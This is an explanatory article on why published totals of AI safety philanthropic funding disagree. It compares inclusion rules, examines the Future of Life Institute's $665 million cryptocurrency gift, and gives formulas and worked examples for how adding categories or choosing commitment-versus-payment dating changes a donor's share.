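# Deciding Which Grants Count as AI Safety Funding

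## What is counted, and why published totals disagree

AI safety funding is money that donors give to people and organisations working to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Nobody keeps an official total, so anyone who wants one has to add up the grants that foundations publish and decide which ones count. The totals differ even for a single funder in a single year. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest funder. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in technical AI safety giving for 2024. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives $63.6 million for the same year, based on entries in the funder's public database. Coefficient Giving's September post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security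 and field-building at $168 million.

The largest of these totals is more than three and a half times the smallest, but they could all be correct because they cover different sets of grants. McAleese could count only what the funder had published.

### What the money is for and who gives it

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, describe the aim as reducing the worst risks from advanced AI. These include loss of human control over AI systems, changes too rapid for institutions to cope with, and extreme misuse, such as the design of biological weapons. Coefficient Giving funds three kinds of work against these risks. The first makes AI progress visible, through tests of what models can do and forecasts of what comes next. The second develops safeguards, including technical methods for making models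 behave as intended and policy proposals. The third is field-building, which covers fellowships, courses, conferences and career advice. Technical AI safety is therefore only part of what the largest funder means by AI safety, and other funders and people who count grants draw the outer boundary elsewhere.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who want to raise money, donate it or work in grantmaking, lists about ten others, all much smaller:

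- Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and runs some funds of its own.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research, most of it outside AI safety.
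- The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Its parent, EA Funds, has announced a successor in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 and plans large ones.

Several of these funders give to causes other than AI, so anyone adding up AI safety funding has to pick out the relevant grants. They also give to one another. According to McAleese, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' grants together without a correction counts that money twice.

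### Grant records, commitments and shares

Every count of AI safety funding is built from grant records, the entries funders publish for individual grants. A full record includes the funder, recipient, amount, date, purpose, and the label of the programme under which the funder lists the grant. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a copy of one of Coefficient Giving's records, has all six. It lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025, to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. The grant is labelled "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and is meant to expand the technical research team, start an internship and fellowship programme, and support a governance team. The record offers no way to divide the amount between research, training and governance.

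Other funders record less. When EA Funds opened its database, it listed the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the payout amount, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*.

The FAR.AI figure is a commitment, which is money a funder has approved and may pay over several years. A payment is money that reaches the grantee. If FAR.AI receives equal instalments, counting commitments puts the whole $28.7 million in 2025, while counting payments puts about $9.6 million in each year. Cancelled grants make little difference here, since Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves are eventually funded. The choice of date matters more. A grant has an approval date, a later payment date, and an official start date between them, which is by default the day the last party signs, according to the funder's guidance for grantees, *Public Frequently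 Asked Questions Institutions*. A grant approved in December can therefore easily fall in either of two years, depending on which date is used.

A donor's share is that donor's counted grants divided by all counted grants in the same period. McAleese counts $111.2 million in grants from all funders in 2024, including some government and company grants. Coefficient Giving gave $63.6 million of that, or 57%. Both numbers must follow the same inclusion rule, the written test that decides whether a grant counts. Dividing Coefficient Giving's own figure of $168 million by McAleese's total would give an impossible share of 151%.

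### Taking the 2024 gap apart

Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024. That is close enough to the later figure of $46 million to suggest that both are commitments, counted in much the same way. Coefficient Giving has not explained the small difference, but rounding or later revisions to grant amounts, which do occur, could account for it.

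The other figure, $28 million for 2024, comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. It is the total for entries in the grants database labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excluding policy grants.

| Figure for 2024 | Who counted | What it covers | What it omits or may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 million | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Database entries under the AI label, minus policy | The last part of the year; unpublished grants; most money from donors other than Good Ventures |
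| $46 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety | Governance; most training and community work |
| $63.6 million | McAleese | Database entries aimed at risks from advanced AI, technical or not | Unpublished grants; most money from donors other than Good Ventures; grants to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building | Possibly governance |

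The difference between $46 million and $168 million comes mostly from which categories of grant are counted. Both figures are the funder's own, so neither depends on what the database contains, and the $122 million between them should consist mainly of grants for security and field-building. The exact makeup is unknown because Coefficient Giving gives no breakdown of the $168 million and does not state whether the two figures treat outside donors' money the same way. The biggest unknown is whether the $168 million includes governance grants. Berger describes separate teams for technical safety, for governance and policy, and for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. The description of the $168 million does not mention policy, but the same post discusses the funder's policy hiring, and its examples of recent AI grants include one to the forecasting group Epoch AI that the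 head of the governance programme co-recommended.

The $28 million covers roughly the same category as the funder's own $46 million, so comparing them helps show the effect of the database itself. Because the $28 million covers only part of 2024, it first has to be scaled to a full year. The author projects $10.8 million for all of 2024 without evaluations (tests of what models can do), while the non-evaluation part of the $28 million is only about $9 million. Scaling the whole sum by the same ratio gives about $34 million, some $12 million less than the funder's figure. This is a rough estimate, since the author classified most grants from their names alone and kept some field-building grants in. A shortfall is still plausible, and a narrower comparison also shows one. Evaluations and benchmarks make up about $19 million of the $28 million, while Berger reports roughly $25 million for benchmarks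 of AI agents alone, though grants from the last months of the year may explain much of that difference.

The database would fall short for known reasons. Berger notes that it generally omits money the organisation directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Publication also takes time. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how staff considered whether to publish a grant, drafted a description, had the grant's investigator approve it, and sometimes sent it to the grantee. A grantee could ask for a delay, and a backlog could also cause one. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes the current practice. Entries typically appear within a few months, and the funder rarely withholds a grant. McAleese updated his tally in January 2025, so he probably missed some grants from autumn 2024.

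His total is nevertheless higher than the funder's $46 million, and that allows a small calculation. Let *u* be the technical grants missing from his tally for any reason, and *c* the non-technical grants he included. Then

63.6 = 46 − *u* + *c*, so *c* = 17.6 + *u*.

He included $17.6 million of non-technical grants if the database was complete, or nearly $30 million if it was missing $12 million, as the comparison above suggests. In either case, including non-technical grants raised his total by more than the missing grants lowered it. The calculation assumes that he and the funder assign grants to the same years, which nobody outside the organisation can check.

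The remaining gap, from $63.6 million to $168 million, cannot be broken down this way. Multi-year grants do not explain it, because both counts put the full amount of a grant in one year. Differences in labelling probably explain much of it. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, another copy of a funder's record, describes a $999,000 grant for a fellowship for journalists who want to cover AI and other emerging technologies. Coefficient Giving listed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so a search by the AI label will miss it. Money from outside donors may also explain part of the gap. Berger put it at about 15% of all the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024, and 15% of $168 million would be $25 million. But that percentage covers every cause, including a fund of more than $100 million against lead poisoning, so the share for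 AI could be far lower. Even the full $25 million would leave nearly $80 million to be explained by categories, unpublished grants and dates.

### Earlier counts

The same difficulties affect estimates of the field's growth. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017, although later writers usually quote about $9 million for that year. For 2019, *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated $40 million. McAleese built a yearly series from grant databases, in which Open Philanthropy alone accounts for $73 million in 2022, $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. (The funder's own figure for technical work in 2024 is also $46 million, by coincidence.) The field has clearly grown, but these numbers can't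 be read as a single series. The 2017 count assigns money to the year when grantees spent it and includes safety teams inside companies. 80,000 Hours averaged three years of Open Philanthropy's grants to smooth out the large ones, and added a guess for other donors.

### Who uses the totals

Donors use published totals to find funding gaps. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* directs them to work that the largest funder does not support, such as political campaigns and most research on the mathematical theory of agents. It guesses that many groups doing such work can reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. That guess depends on each donor's share of the total, and therefore on what the total includes. 80,000 Hours looked for gaps between causes by comparing AI's 13% share of effective altruism's money and labour with the 28%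 that attendees at a 2020 meeting thought ideal. Many of those attendees worked for organisations focused on the long-term future.

Researchers cite the totals when they argue for more money or different priorities. Andrew Critch's *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment* takes its figure of about $9 million a year from a database by Sebastian Farquhar, which Critch says defines alignment research much more broadly than he does. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* uses the $28 million tally to argue that Open Philanthropy's technical funding, excluding evaluations, had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

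Funders also use totals to recruit other donors. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, four to nearly seven times McAleese's total for the same year. Using McAleese's total would make the comparison much more striking, with climate spending roughly 80 to 135 times as large.

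Critics of the field's influence care about how large AI safety has become, both in itself and within effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of its early money. 80,000 Hours answered the charge that AI dominates effective altruism by noting that AI received only 10% of the movement's funding in 2019. According to the same article, though, AI accounted for 18% of the work reported by the movement's most engaged members, more than any other cause.

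## Choosing the rule for what counts

A coder, the person who marks each grant as in or out of the count, can use five kinds of inclusion rule, based on: the grant's stated purpose, the activity it pays for, the organisation that receives it, the funder's own label, or the donor's identity. Most published counts combine two or three of these, not always explicitly. The choice hardly matters for a core grant, such as one for alignment research at a nonprofit, because every rule gives the same result. It matters a great deal for a single gift of $665 million, which is larger than one of the published totals that exclude it.

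### Stated purpose

McAleese counts research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and the labour market. He excludes these topics because he considers the risks from advanced AI more important and more neglected.

To apply such a rule, a coder needs a sentence or two about what each grant is for, and sometimes that is enough. Open Philanthropy describes a $2.4 million grant to FAR AI as support for several alignment research projects. It also gave the Effective Institutions Project $400,000 for fundraising, advice to philanthropists, research and outreach. These activities differ, but they all relate to AI governance, so the grant's purpose is clear.

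The rule also helps to find AI safety grants to organisations not usually associated with the field. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), describes a $500,000 grant to the Center for Humane Technology from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on AI. The grant was for AI policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Because the center became known for criticising social media, a coder working from a list of AI safety organisations could easily miss the grant.

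Funders often write little about a grant's purpose, which makes a rule based on stated purpose hard to apply. Open Philanthropy gave the research organisation RAND two gifts, of $2.5 million and $5 million, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who then divided the money among several initiatives. When Open Philanthropy made the gifts, they had no purpose that a coder could test. General support grants, such as Open Philanthropy's $4 million grant to the Center for AI Safety in 2023, are common and have the same gap. A coder who insists on a stated purpose will leave out a good deal of money that clearly belongs in the count.

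### Activity funded

A coder can instead classify grants by the work they fund, counting interpretability research or tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, regardless of the donor's purpose. This requires some technical knowledge and more information than a statement of purpose, but it lets the coder report how much of each kind of work the money buys.

The usual error is to count too much, because the same research can serve several aims. McAleese's estimate of what academic funding contributes to AI safety ranges from $220,000 a year, if only academics connected with effective altruism count, to $64 million, if other academics whose work contributes to safety count too. This roughly 290-fold difference depends largely on how much credit to give research on topics such as robustness and transparency when the researchers weren't thinking about catastrophe. McAleese settles on about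 $1 million, close to the bottom of the range.

Some grants, such as the one to FAR.AI, pay for several activities, so a coder who wants to count only the research has to guess its share of the money.

### Recipient

With a recipient rule, the coder lists AI safety organisations and counts whatever they receive. The coder makes a few hundred judgements about organisations instead of thousands about grants. General support grants are no longer hard to classify, and tax filings can supply the missing data for funders that publish nothing.

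Campos and Schiff take a similar approach in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, defining the sector as the actors and organisations that try to mitigate extreme AI risks through private philanthropy. They too judge by purpose, but they judge organisations instead of grants. They distinguish the sector from AI ethics, but concede that the two communities share many concerns and that any such description will misrepresent some of their members.

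The rule can count money spent on other causes if a listed organisation also works on those. FLI, for example, also funds work on nuclear war and biodiversity loss, according to its spokesperson in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). The rule can also miss AI safety money that goes to unlisted organisations, such as the Center for Humane Technology. It works best for small, specialised nonprofits and worst for universities and large policy institutes.

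### Funder's label

This rule takes the least work to apply. The coder opens a funder's database, filters by programme and adds up the amounts. Two people who do this on the same day should get the same number, which is hard to guarantee with any of the other rules.

80,000 Hours used labels for most of its 2019 estimate. It took its categories from Open Philanthropy's focus areas, so a grant labeled biosecurity could not also count toward the $40 million for AI. Labels are attractive for comparing causes because each dollar appears in only one row, and the rows add up to $416 million for the whole movement.

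A coder who follows the funder's labels inherits every filing decision the funder made, including the one that put a fellowship for journalists covering AI under community growth. Some funds have no AI label. The Long-Term Future Fund also supports work on pandemics and other risks, so McAleese had to estimate that about two thirds of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023 went to AI safety. Software can add missing labels, but somebody has to check them.

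### Who the donor is

80,000 Hours used a second rule for money that did not come from Open Philanthropy, leaving out donors who don't explicitly give under the banner of effective altruism. Otherwise it might have had to include billions of dollars for global health, pandemic prevention and climate change. It also left out the Gates Foundation, which had "said some nice things" about the movement. 80,000 Hours called the result "a very vague boundary".

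To apply this rule, a coder has to know what a donor believes or which movement the donor belongs to, and grant records don't contain that information. The rule suited 80,000 Hours' question, which was how one movement divides its resources. It would be a poor general test for AI safety funding because it leaves out identical research funded by donors outside the movement.

Even the identity of the donor can be unclear. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replying to lukeprog objected to the phrase "OP has given" because Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures pays them. This distinction doesn't affect total funding, but the coder has to choose one name and use it consistently when calculating a donor's share.

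Researchers can also end up applying a donor rule without stating it. McAleese defines AI safety by its purpose but looks for it mainly among effective-altruist funds and leading AI companies, so he may miss a grant with the right purpose from an unfamiliar foundation. Anyone who builds a count from a handful of databases has the same problem.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models future funding from only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of the AI company Anthropic. Chuzeville starts with an external estimate of $37–100 billion a year in broad philanthropic spending, then narrows it to "strict" AI safety using assumptions about when the donors can sell their shares, how fast they pay out the money and which causes they choose. The result is $0.22 billion in 2025 and $6.84 billion in 2028.

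Chuzeville's post doesn't define "strict." The 2028 figure is between 7% and 18% of the broad estimate, and readers can't tell how much of that reduction comes from the inclusion rule and how much from timing. The post uses an assumed percentage instead of a written test. That may be good enough for a scenario, which is all Chuzeville claims to offer, but nobody could use it to classify an actual grant.

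### The $665 million gift

Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of that year's AI debate, that effective-altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI existential risk" ecosystem since 2014. She based the figure on funders' websites and public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest included grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, which closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Her exclusions match McAleese's almost word for word, although he wanted to help people find funding and she wanted to expose an influence campaign, so people who disagree about the field can evidently agree on a rule for counting its funding.

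Another summary gave a total of $883 million. In a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that neither total included $665 million that FLI had received. She added it to both and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, though the first sum is actually $1.165 billion. She didn't explain in the post what the $883 million covers.

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a volatile "memecoin". FLI had started the year with $2.4 million, according to Bordelon, and its spokesperson put the final value of the gift at $665.8 million.

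| Year | Contributions FLI received | What FLI recorded as grants to organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $13.4 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $372.7 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $7.3 million |

The contributions come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The 2021 grants come from the nonprofit database Intellispect, the 2022 grants from Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, and the 2023 and 2024 grants from its *Audited Financial Statements*.

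FLI's $372.7 million in grants for 2022 almost certainly wasn't one of the largest AI safety grant programmes ever, although the total alone would make it one. FLI's spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the money had gone to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants later, and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes part of the gift as an endowment. Most of the 2022 "grants" were therefore probably transfers of savings between accounts. Even in 2021, $10 million of the $13.4 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for unspecified work in support of FLI's mission.

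FLI also lost $274 million, or about 41% of the gift, before anyone could spend it. It recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and an investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022.

The distinction between receiving money and granting it matters little for an organisation that spends its income within a year or two. It matters more for FLI, which saves money, passes money on and also runs its own programmes. If a coder counts both Buterin's gift and the grants FLI makes from it, the same dollars go into the total twice. They could even go in three times. The Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation with some of the same officers, received $25.0 million in 2022, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. If that money came from FLI, it was part of Buterin's gift, and so was any grant the foundation went on to make.

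From 2021 to 2025, FLI spent about $102 million on all its activities, excluding the 2022 grants. That is 15% of the $665 million gift. The figure is too low if some of the 2022 grants went to real projects, or if the donor-advised fund paid grantees directly. Spending is also rising, and grants reached $26.7 million in 2025. But only very large corrections would bring the total close to the size of the gift.

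Whether the gift belongs in a count depends on the rule:

- **Recipient:** all of it counts, if FLI is on the list.
- **Stated purpose:** the gift fails or is impossible to code, because Buterin attached no conditions.
- **Activity:** only the part that FLI or its grantees spend on AI counts, in the year they spend it.
- **Funder's label:** nothing counts, since the gift was missing from the databases.
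- **Donor:** everything depends on whether Buterin is an effective altruist. Weiss-Blatt treats him as one.

McAleese says he left the gift out of his chart, but he includes other large cryptocurrency donations, such as $25 million to FLI and $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He doesn't explain why he treats them differently. Leaving out an endowment is defensible, but the exclusion should be part of the rule, not an exception for one very large gift.

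Weiss-Blatt's sum has the opposite fault. She added an endowment, at its original value, to grant totals of $500 million and $883 million. Counted that way, Buterin would be the largest donor by two to one on Campos and Schiff's figure of $330 million for Open Philanthropy's grants to the field by 2023, even though she has called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

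David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence that a network of billionaires was manufacturing public distrust of AI. Roytburg repeated Weiss-Blatt's figure in Fortune, reporting that, by Weiss-Blatt's account, the donors had poured more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk. This wording treats FLI's savings as money already put into those efforts. Grants alone may well have passed $1 billion by then, since $883 million was not far short, but confirming this would need a separate count.

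Open Philanthropy responded to the accusation without confirming or disputing the $1 billion figure. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that technology and scientific progress had drastically improved human well-being, and that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, a view the spokesperson said leaders across the political spectrum shared. The spokesperson added that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks.

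### Which rule fits which question

Someone who wants to know the size of the research effort should count grants by the activity they fund, whatever the donor believes, and include only research intended to improve AI safety, not research that just happens to be relevant. Endowment money should be counted only when it is spent, because it doesn't pay for any research until then.

A recipient rule, which counts all the money an organisation receives, is the right one for measuring how far it depends on one donor. A nonprofit pays its rent from all its income, whatever label the funder put on each grant. In her 2023 article, Weiss-Blatt wrote that the Center for AI Safety got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy, and that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of FLI's. The FLI figure can't be right for its whole history, because Buterin's $665 million gift alone makes up about 94% of all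 the contributions in FLI's tax filings from 2014 to 2024. Any measure of FLI's dependence on one donor has to include that gift, even though it distorts a total of grants.

Influence on policy is harder to measure in dollars. FLI spent only $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, but four groups it funds were advising the US government's AI Safety Institute by early 2024, according to Bordelon. In 2021, FLI gave the nonprofit The Future Society $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act, an amount too small to show in most rounded totals. A coder should therefore look for policy work under any label and from any donor, and list the recipients by name next to the sum.

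Weiss-Blatt's interest in the endowment makes more sense here, because an organisation with large reserves can expand quickly and doesn't need to please donors. Its reserves still belong on a separate line, at their current value. FLI's spokesperson also noted that the law caps its lobbying at $1 million a year. A grand total also makes hundreds of separate groups look like one actor. The student and blogger Matthew Adelstein raised roughly this objection when he told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest.

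### A model rule

For a general-purpose total, stated purpose is the best place to start, because people define the field itself by what it is trying to prevent. The other rules can then fill the gaps. Activity is useful for grants with no stated purpose, and for dividing up the total so that readers with a narrower definition can subtract what they don't want. A workable version fits in six lines:

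1. Count a grant if its written purpose is to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, whoever gives or receives it.
2. If a grant has no written purpose, go by what the recipient does with the money. If nobody can tell, list the grant as unclear and keep it out of the total.
3. Record each grant's main activity, such as technical research, governance or field-building, and report a subtotal for each.
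4. Leave out transfers to regranting funds, donor-advised funds and endowments. Count what they pay out for AI safety work.
5. Flag every multi-aim grant, meaning one that also serves another cause, and give the total with and without these grants.
6. Enter the full commitment in the year the funder approved it.

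## How adding or dropping a category changes a donor's share

Adding a category of grants to a count can raise or lower a donor's share of the total, because the donor may have funded some of the new category too. The largest donor's share falls only if that donor funded a smaller share of the new category than of the grants already counted.

### The formulas

Suppose the grants in a count add up to *T* dollars, and one donor gave a fraction *s* of that. A coder then adds a new category worth *N* dollars, of which the donor gave a fraction *c*. The donor's counted grants rise from *sT* to *sT* + *cN*, and the total rises from *T* to *T* + *N*, so

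new share = (*sT* + *cN*) / (*T* + *N*).

Let *w* be the new category's fraction of the enlarged total, *N* / (*T* + *N*). The older grants make up the remaining 1 − *w*, and the formula becomes

new share = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wc*.

When a category is added, a donor's new share of the total is the average of their old share, *s*, and their share of the added category, *c*, weighted by size. If the added category makes up a fraction *w* of the new total, the donor's share changes by *w*(*c* − *s*), so it rises only if *c* is greater than *s*. The category's size affects how far the share moves, but not the direction.

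For dropping a category, *s* and *w* refer to the count before the drop. The donor loses *wc* of the old total and the count shrinks to 1 − *w* of its old size, so

new share = (*s* − *wc*) / (1 − *w*).

Here the share falls if *c* is greater than *s*. If a coder counts only a fraction of a grant, that fraction goes into both the donor's grants and the total, and both formulas still hold.

They also work for other parts of a count, such as the proportion that goes to field-building. A commenter on *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of technical field-building under its capacity-building label, which the analysis left out. Everything in that category is field-building, so *c* is 100% and adding it must raise the proportion.

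### An invented example

Suppose a donor gave $60 million of the $100 million counted as AI safety funding. The coder considers adding $50 million of community building grants, $45 million of which came from this donor, and $50 million of AI ethics grants, none of which came from this donor. The coder also considers dropping the $30 million of governance grants already counted, $27 million of which came from this donor.

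| Count | Donor's grants ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Add community building | 105 | 150 | 70% |
| Add ethics | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| Add both | 105 | 200 | 52.5% |
| Drop governance | 33 | 70 | 47.1% |

Adding community building's 50 brings the total to 150, so *w* is one third and the donor's share becomes ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 90% = 70%. For governance, *w* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.9, so dropping it changes the share to (0.6 − 0.27) / 0.7 = 47.1%.

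The two counts of $150 million are equally broad, but the donor's share is 70% in one and 40% in the other. The narrowest count in the table doesn't have the highest share. Someone who wanted this donor to look less dominant could leave out governance or add ethics.

Adding both categories doubles the total but lowers the share by only 7.5 points, because one category raises the share and the other lowers it. If the ethics grants came to $25 million instead of $50 million, the donor would have given $105 million of $175 million, and the share would still be 60%. Two people could then report the same share while disagreeing about whether $75 million of grants count, so a share should always appear next to its total.

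Adding community building alone raises the share by 10 points and adding ethics alone lowers it by 20, but adding both gives 52.5%, not the 50% expected from summing the two changes. The effect of each category depends on which one the coder adds first. Ethics lowers the share by 20 points if it comes first, but by 17.5 if community building is already included. A statement such as "ethics grants account for 20 points of the difference" only makes sense if the starting count is clear.

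Dropping a category changes a donor's share more than adding an identical one. Dropping governance lowers the donor's share by 12.9 percentage points, while adding another $30 million category with $27 million from the same donor would raise it by only 6.9 points, to $87 million of $130 million. Shares are therefore more sensitive to disputed grants in narrow counts, where each grant is a larger part of the total.

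When nobody knows who paid for a category, *c* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the donor's new share lies between (1 − *w*)*s* and (1 − *w*)*s* + *w*. For a $50 million category, that range is 40% to 73.3%. The width of the range equals *w*, so a coder can tell in advance whether tracing the donors is worth the effort.

A donor's share can also fall when the donor gives more. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source such as Good Ventures, so each dollar from another funder can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Grants matched in this way have a *c* of about 50%. If the donor in the example gave $25 million more and others matched it, the donor's share would drop from 60% to 56.7%.

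### The same calculation with real grants

International giving by large US foundations shows how big these effects can be. According to Foundation Center and Council on Foundations' *The State of Global Giving by U.S. Foundations* (2018), the total was $35.4 billion from 2011 to 2015, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave 50.7% of it. Health made up 52.5% of the total, and Gates gave 80% of the health money. Dropping health leaves Gates with

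(0.507 − 0.525 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.525) ≈ 18%.

If health grants were excluded, Gates would still be the largest donor, with roughly $3 billion. The second-largest, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, gave $1.1 billion for all international purposes.

Dropping environmental grants instead raises Gates's share to about 55%. These grants made up 10.9% of the total, and Gates gave about 13% of them, judging by the yearly figures with and without Gates.

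Both results are approximate because the percentages used to calculate them may cover slightly different sets of grants. When Foundation Center and the Council on Foundations total grants by subject, they leave out grants to other grantmakers to avoid counting money twice. They include those grants in each foundation's own total.

Their categories also overlap because one grant can count toward several subjects, so the nine subjects they chart add up to 107.7% of all international giving. Using the formula once to drop health and again to drop environment would subtract grants in both subjects twice. A coder can avoid this by giving each grant one main category.

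### Why large grants matter most

A single grant is a very small category, with a *c* of 1 if the donor made it and 0 otherwise. Adding a $10 million grant from the donor in the example raises the share from 60% to 63.6%. Adding a hundred $10,000 grants from the same donor raises it only to 60.4%. The hundred small grants take far more work to classify, but misclassifying all of them would barely change the share.

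Average grant size varies widely between funders. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totaling about $400 million, or $1.8 million each on average. It lists 234 grants from Manifund, an open platform that makes small, fast grants, totaling about $6 million, or $26,000 each on average. Four average grants from Coefficient Giving add up to more than Manifund gave in the whole year. Coefficient Giving's true average is probably somewhat lower, because it combines some similar grants into one database entry.

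When one donor gave more than half of the counted funding, other donors' large grants are the most important to classify correctly. In the example, adding a $10 million grant from another donor lowers the share from 60% to 54.5%, a bigger change than adding a $10 million grant from the donor itself. A coder who checks only the largest funder's records can therefore miss the grants that affect its share most. It makes more sense to check all donors' grants together, from largest to smallest.

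Large sums may also need to be divided among donors. The grantee's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, gives one figure for several funders, apparently including $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor. Crediting the whole sum to Coefficient Giving would give it credit for at least $1.3 million from other donors. Checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the total would still be right.

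One grant can change a whole field's funding trend. US foundations' giving to combat climate change rose in 2012 mainly because the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $100 million to the ClimateWorks Foundation, according to Foundation Center and Council on Foundations. Climate giving averaged about $263 million a year between 2011 and 2015, so this grant equaled more than a third of an average year's total.

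### Which year a long grant belongs to

A donor's annual share also depends on whether the coder counts commitments or payments. The nonprofit Candid records the full amount of a grant in the year it is authorised, according to its *Grants data fact sheet*. Under the *Methodology* for its survey of philanthropic donors, the OECD instead estimates annual payments from the length of the project when a foundation reports only commitments.

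Suppose $25 million of the donor's $60 million in the example was a single five-year grant. Apart from this grant, the donor gives $35 million a year and everyone else together gives $40 million.

| Convention | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in year 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 75 (46.7%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Grant spread evenly | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

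The grantee keeps receiving $5 million a year and the donor's other giving hasn't changed, but under the first convention the donor seems to cut back sharply after year 1. The two conventions give the same result only over the full five years.

A real grant of this kind went to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the grant as $11,955,246 over five years, awarded in January 2021. Good Ventures says it updated the amount in April 2024, so totals for 2021 calculated before and after the update may differ.

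The choice of convention affects some donors more than others, because some make far more long grants. In the survey behind Candid's *Where do foundations stand on multiyear funding*, fifty private foundations reported that multi-year grants made up less than 5% of their commitments, while sixteen reported that all their grants were multi-year. Some foundations used "multi-year" for any grant over 12 months and others for any grant over 18, so a coder should record each grant's length in months instead of relying on the label.

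Counting some grants by commitment and others by yearly payments is worse than using either method for all of them. Suppose two donors each approve a five-year, $25 million grant in the same year, and the coder has the commitment for one but only the yearly payments for the other. The first donor's share of their combined grants is 83% in year 1 and zero for the next four years, when it should be 50% throughout. Candid's database carries this risk because most of its amounts are payments, and it generally has authorised amounts only for funders that supply them.

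Counting payments doesn't always make a donor's yearly totals more even, since some foundations pay a large part of a pledge at the start. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How The Chronicle Compiled Its Survey of Giving and Assets* warns about this and about single large grants. The Grainger Foundation in Illinois gave $10.7 million to the University of Illinois Foundation in 2002, and Grainger's payments fell by more than 78% the next year. A coder who follows the model rule and enters whole commitments in the year of approval should therefore report the donor's share over three to five years alongside the annual share.

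### Concentration across all donors

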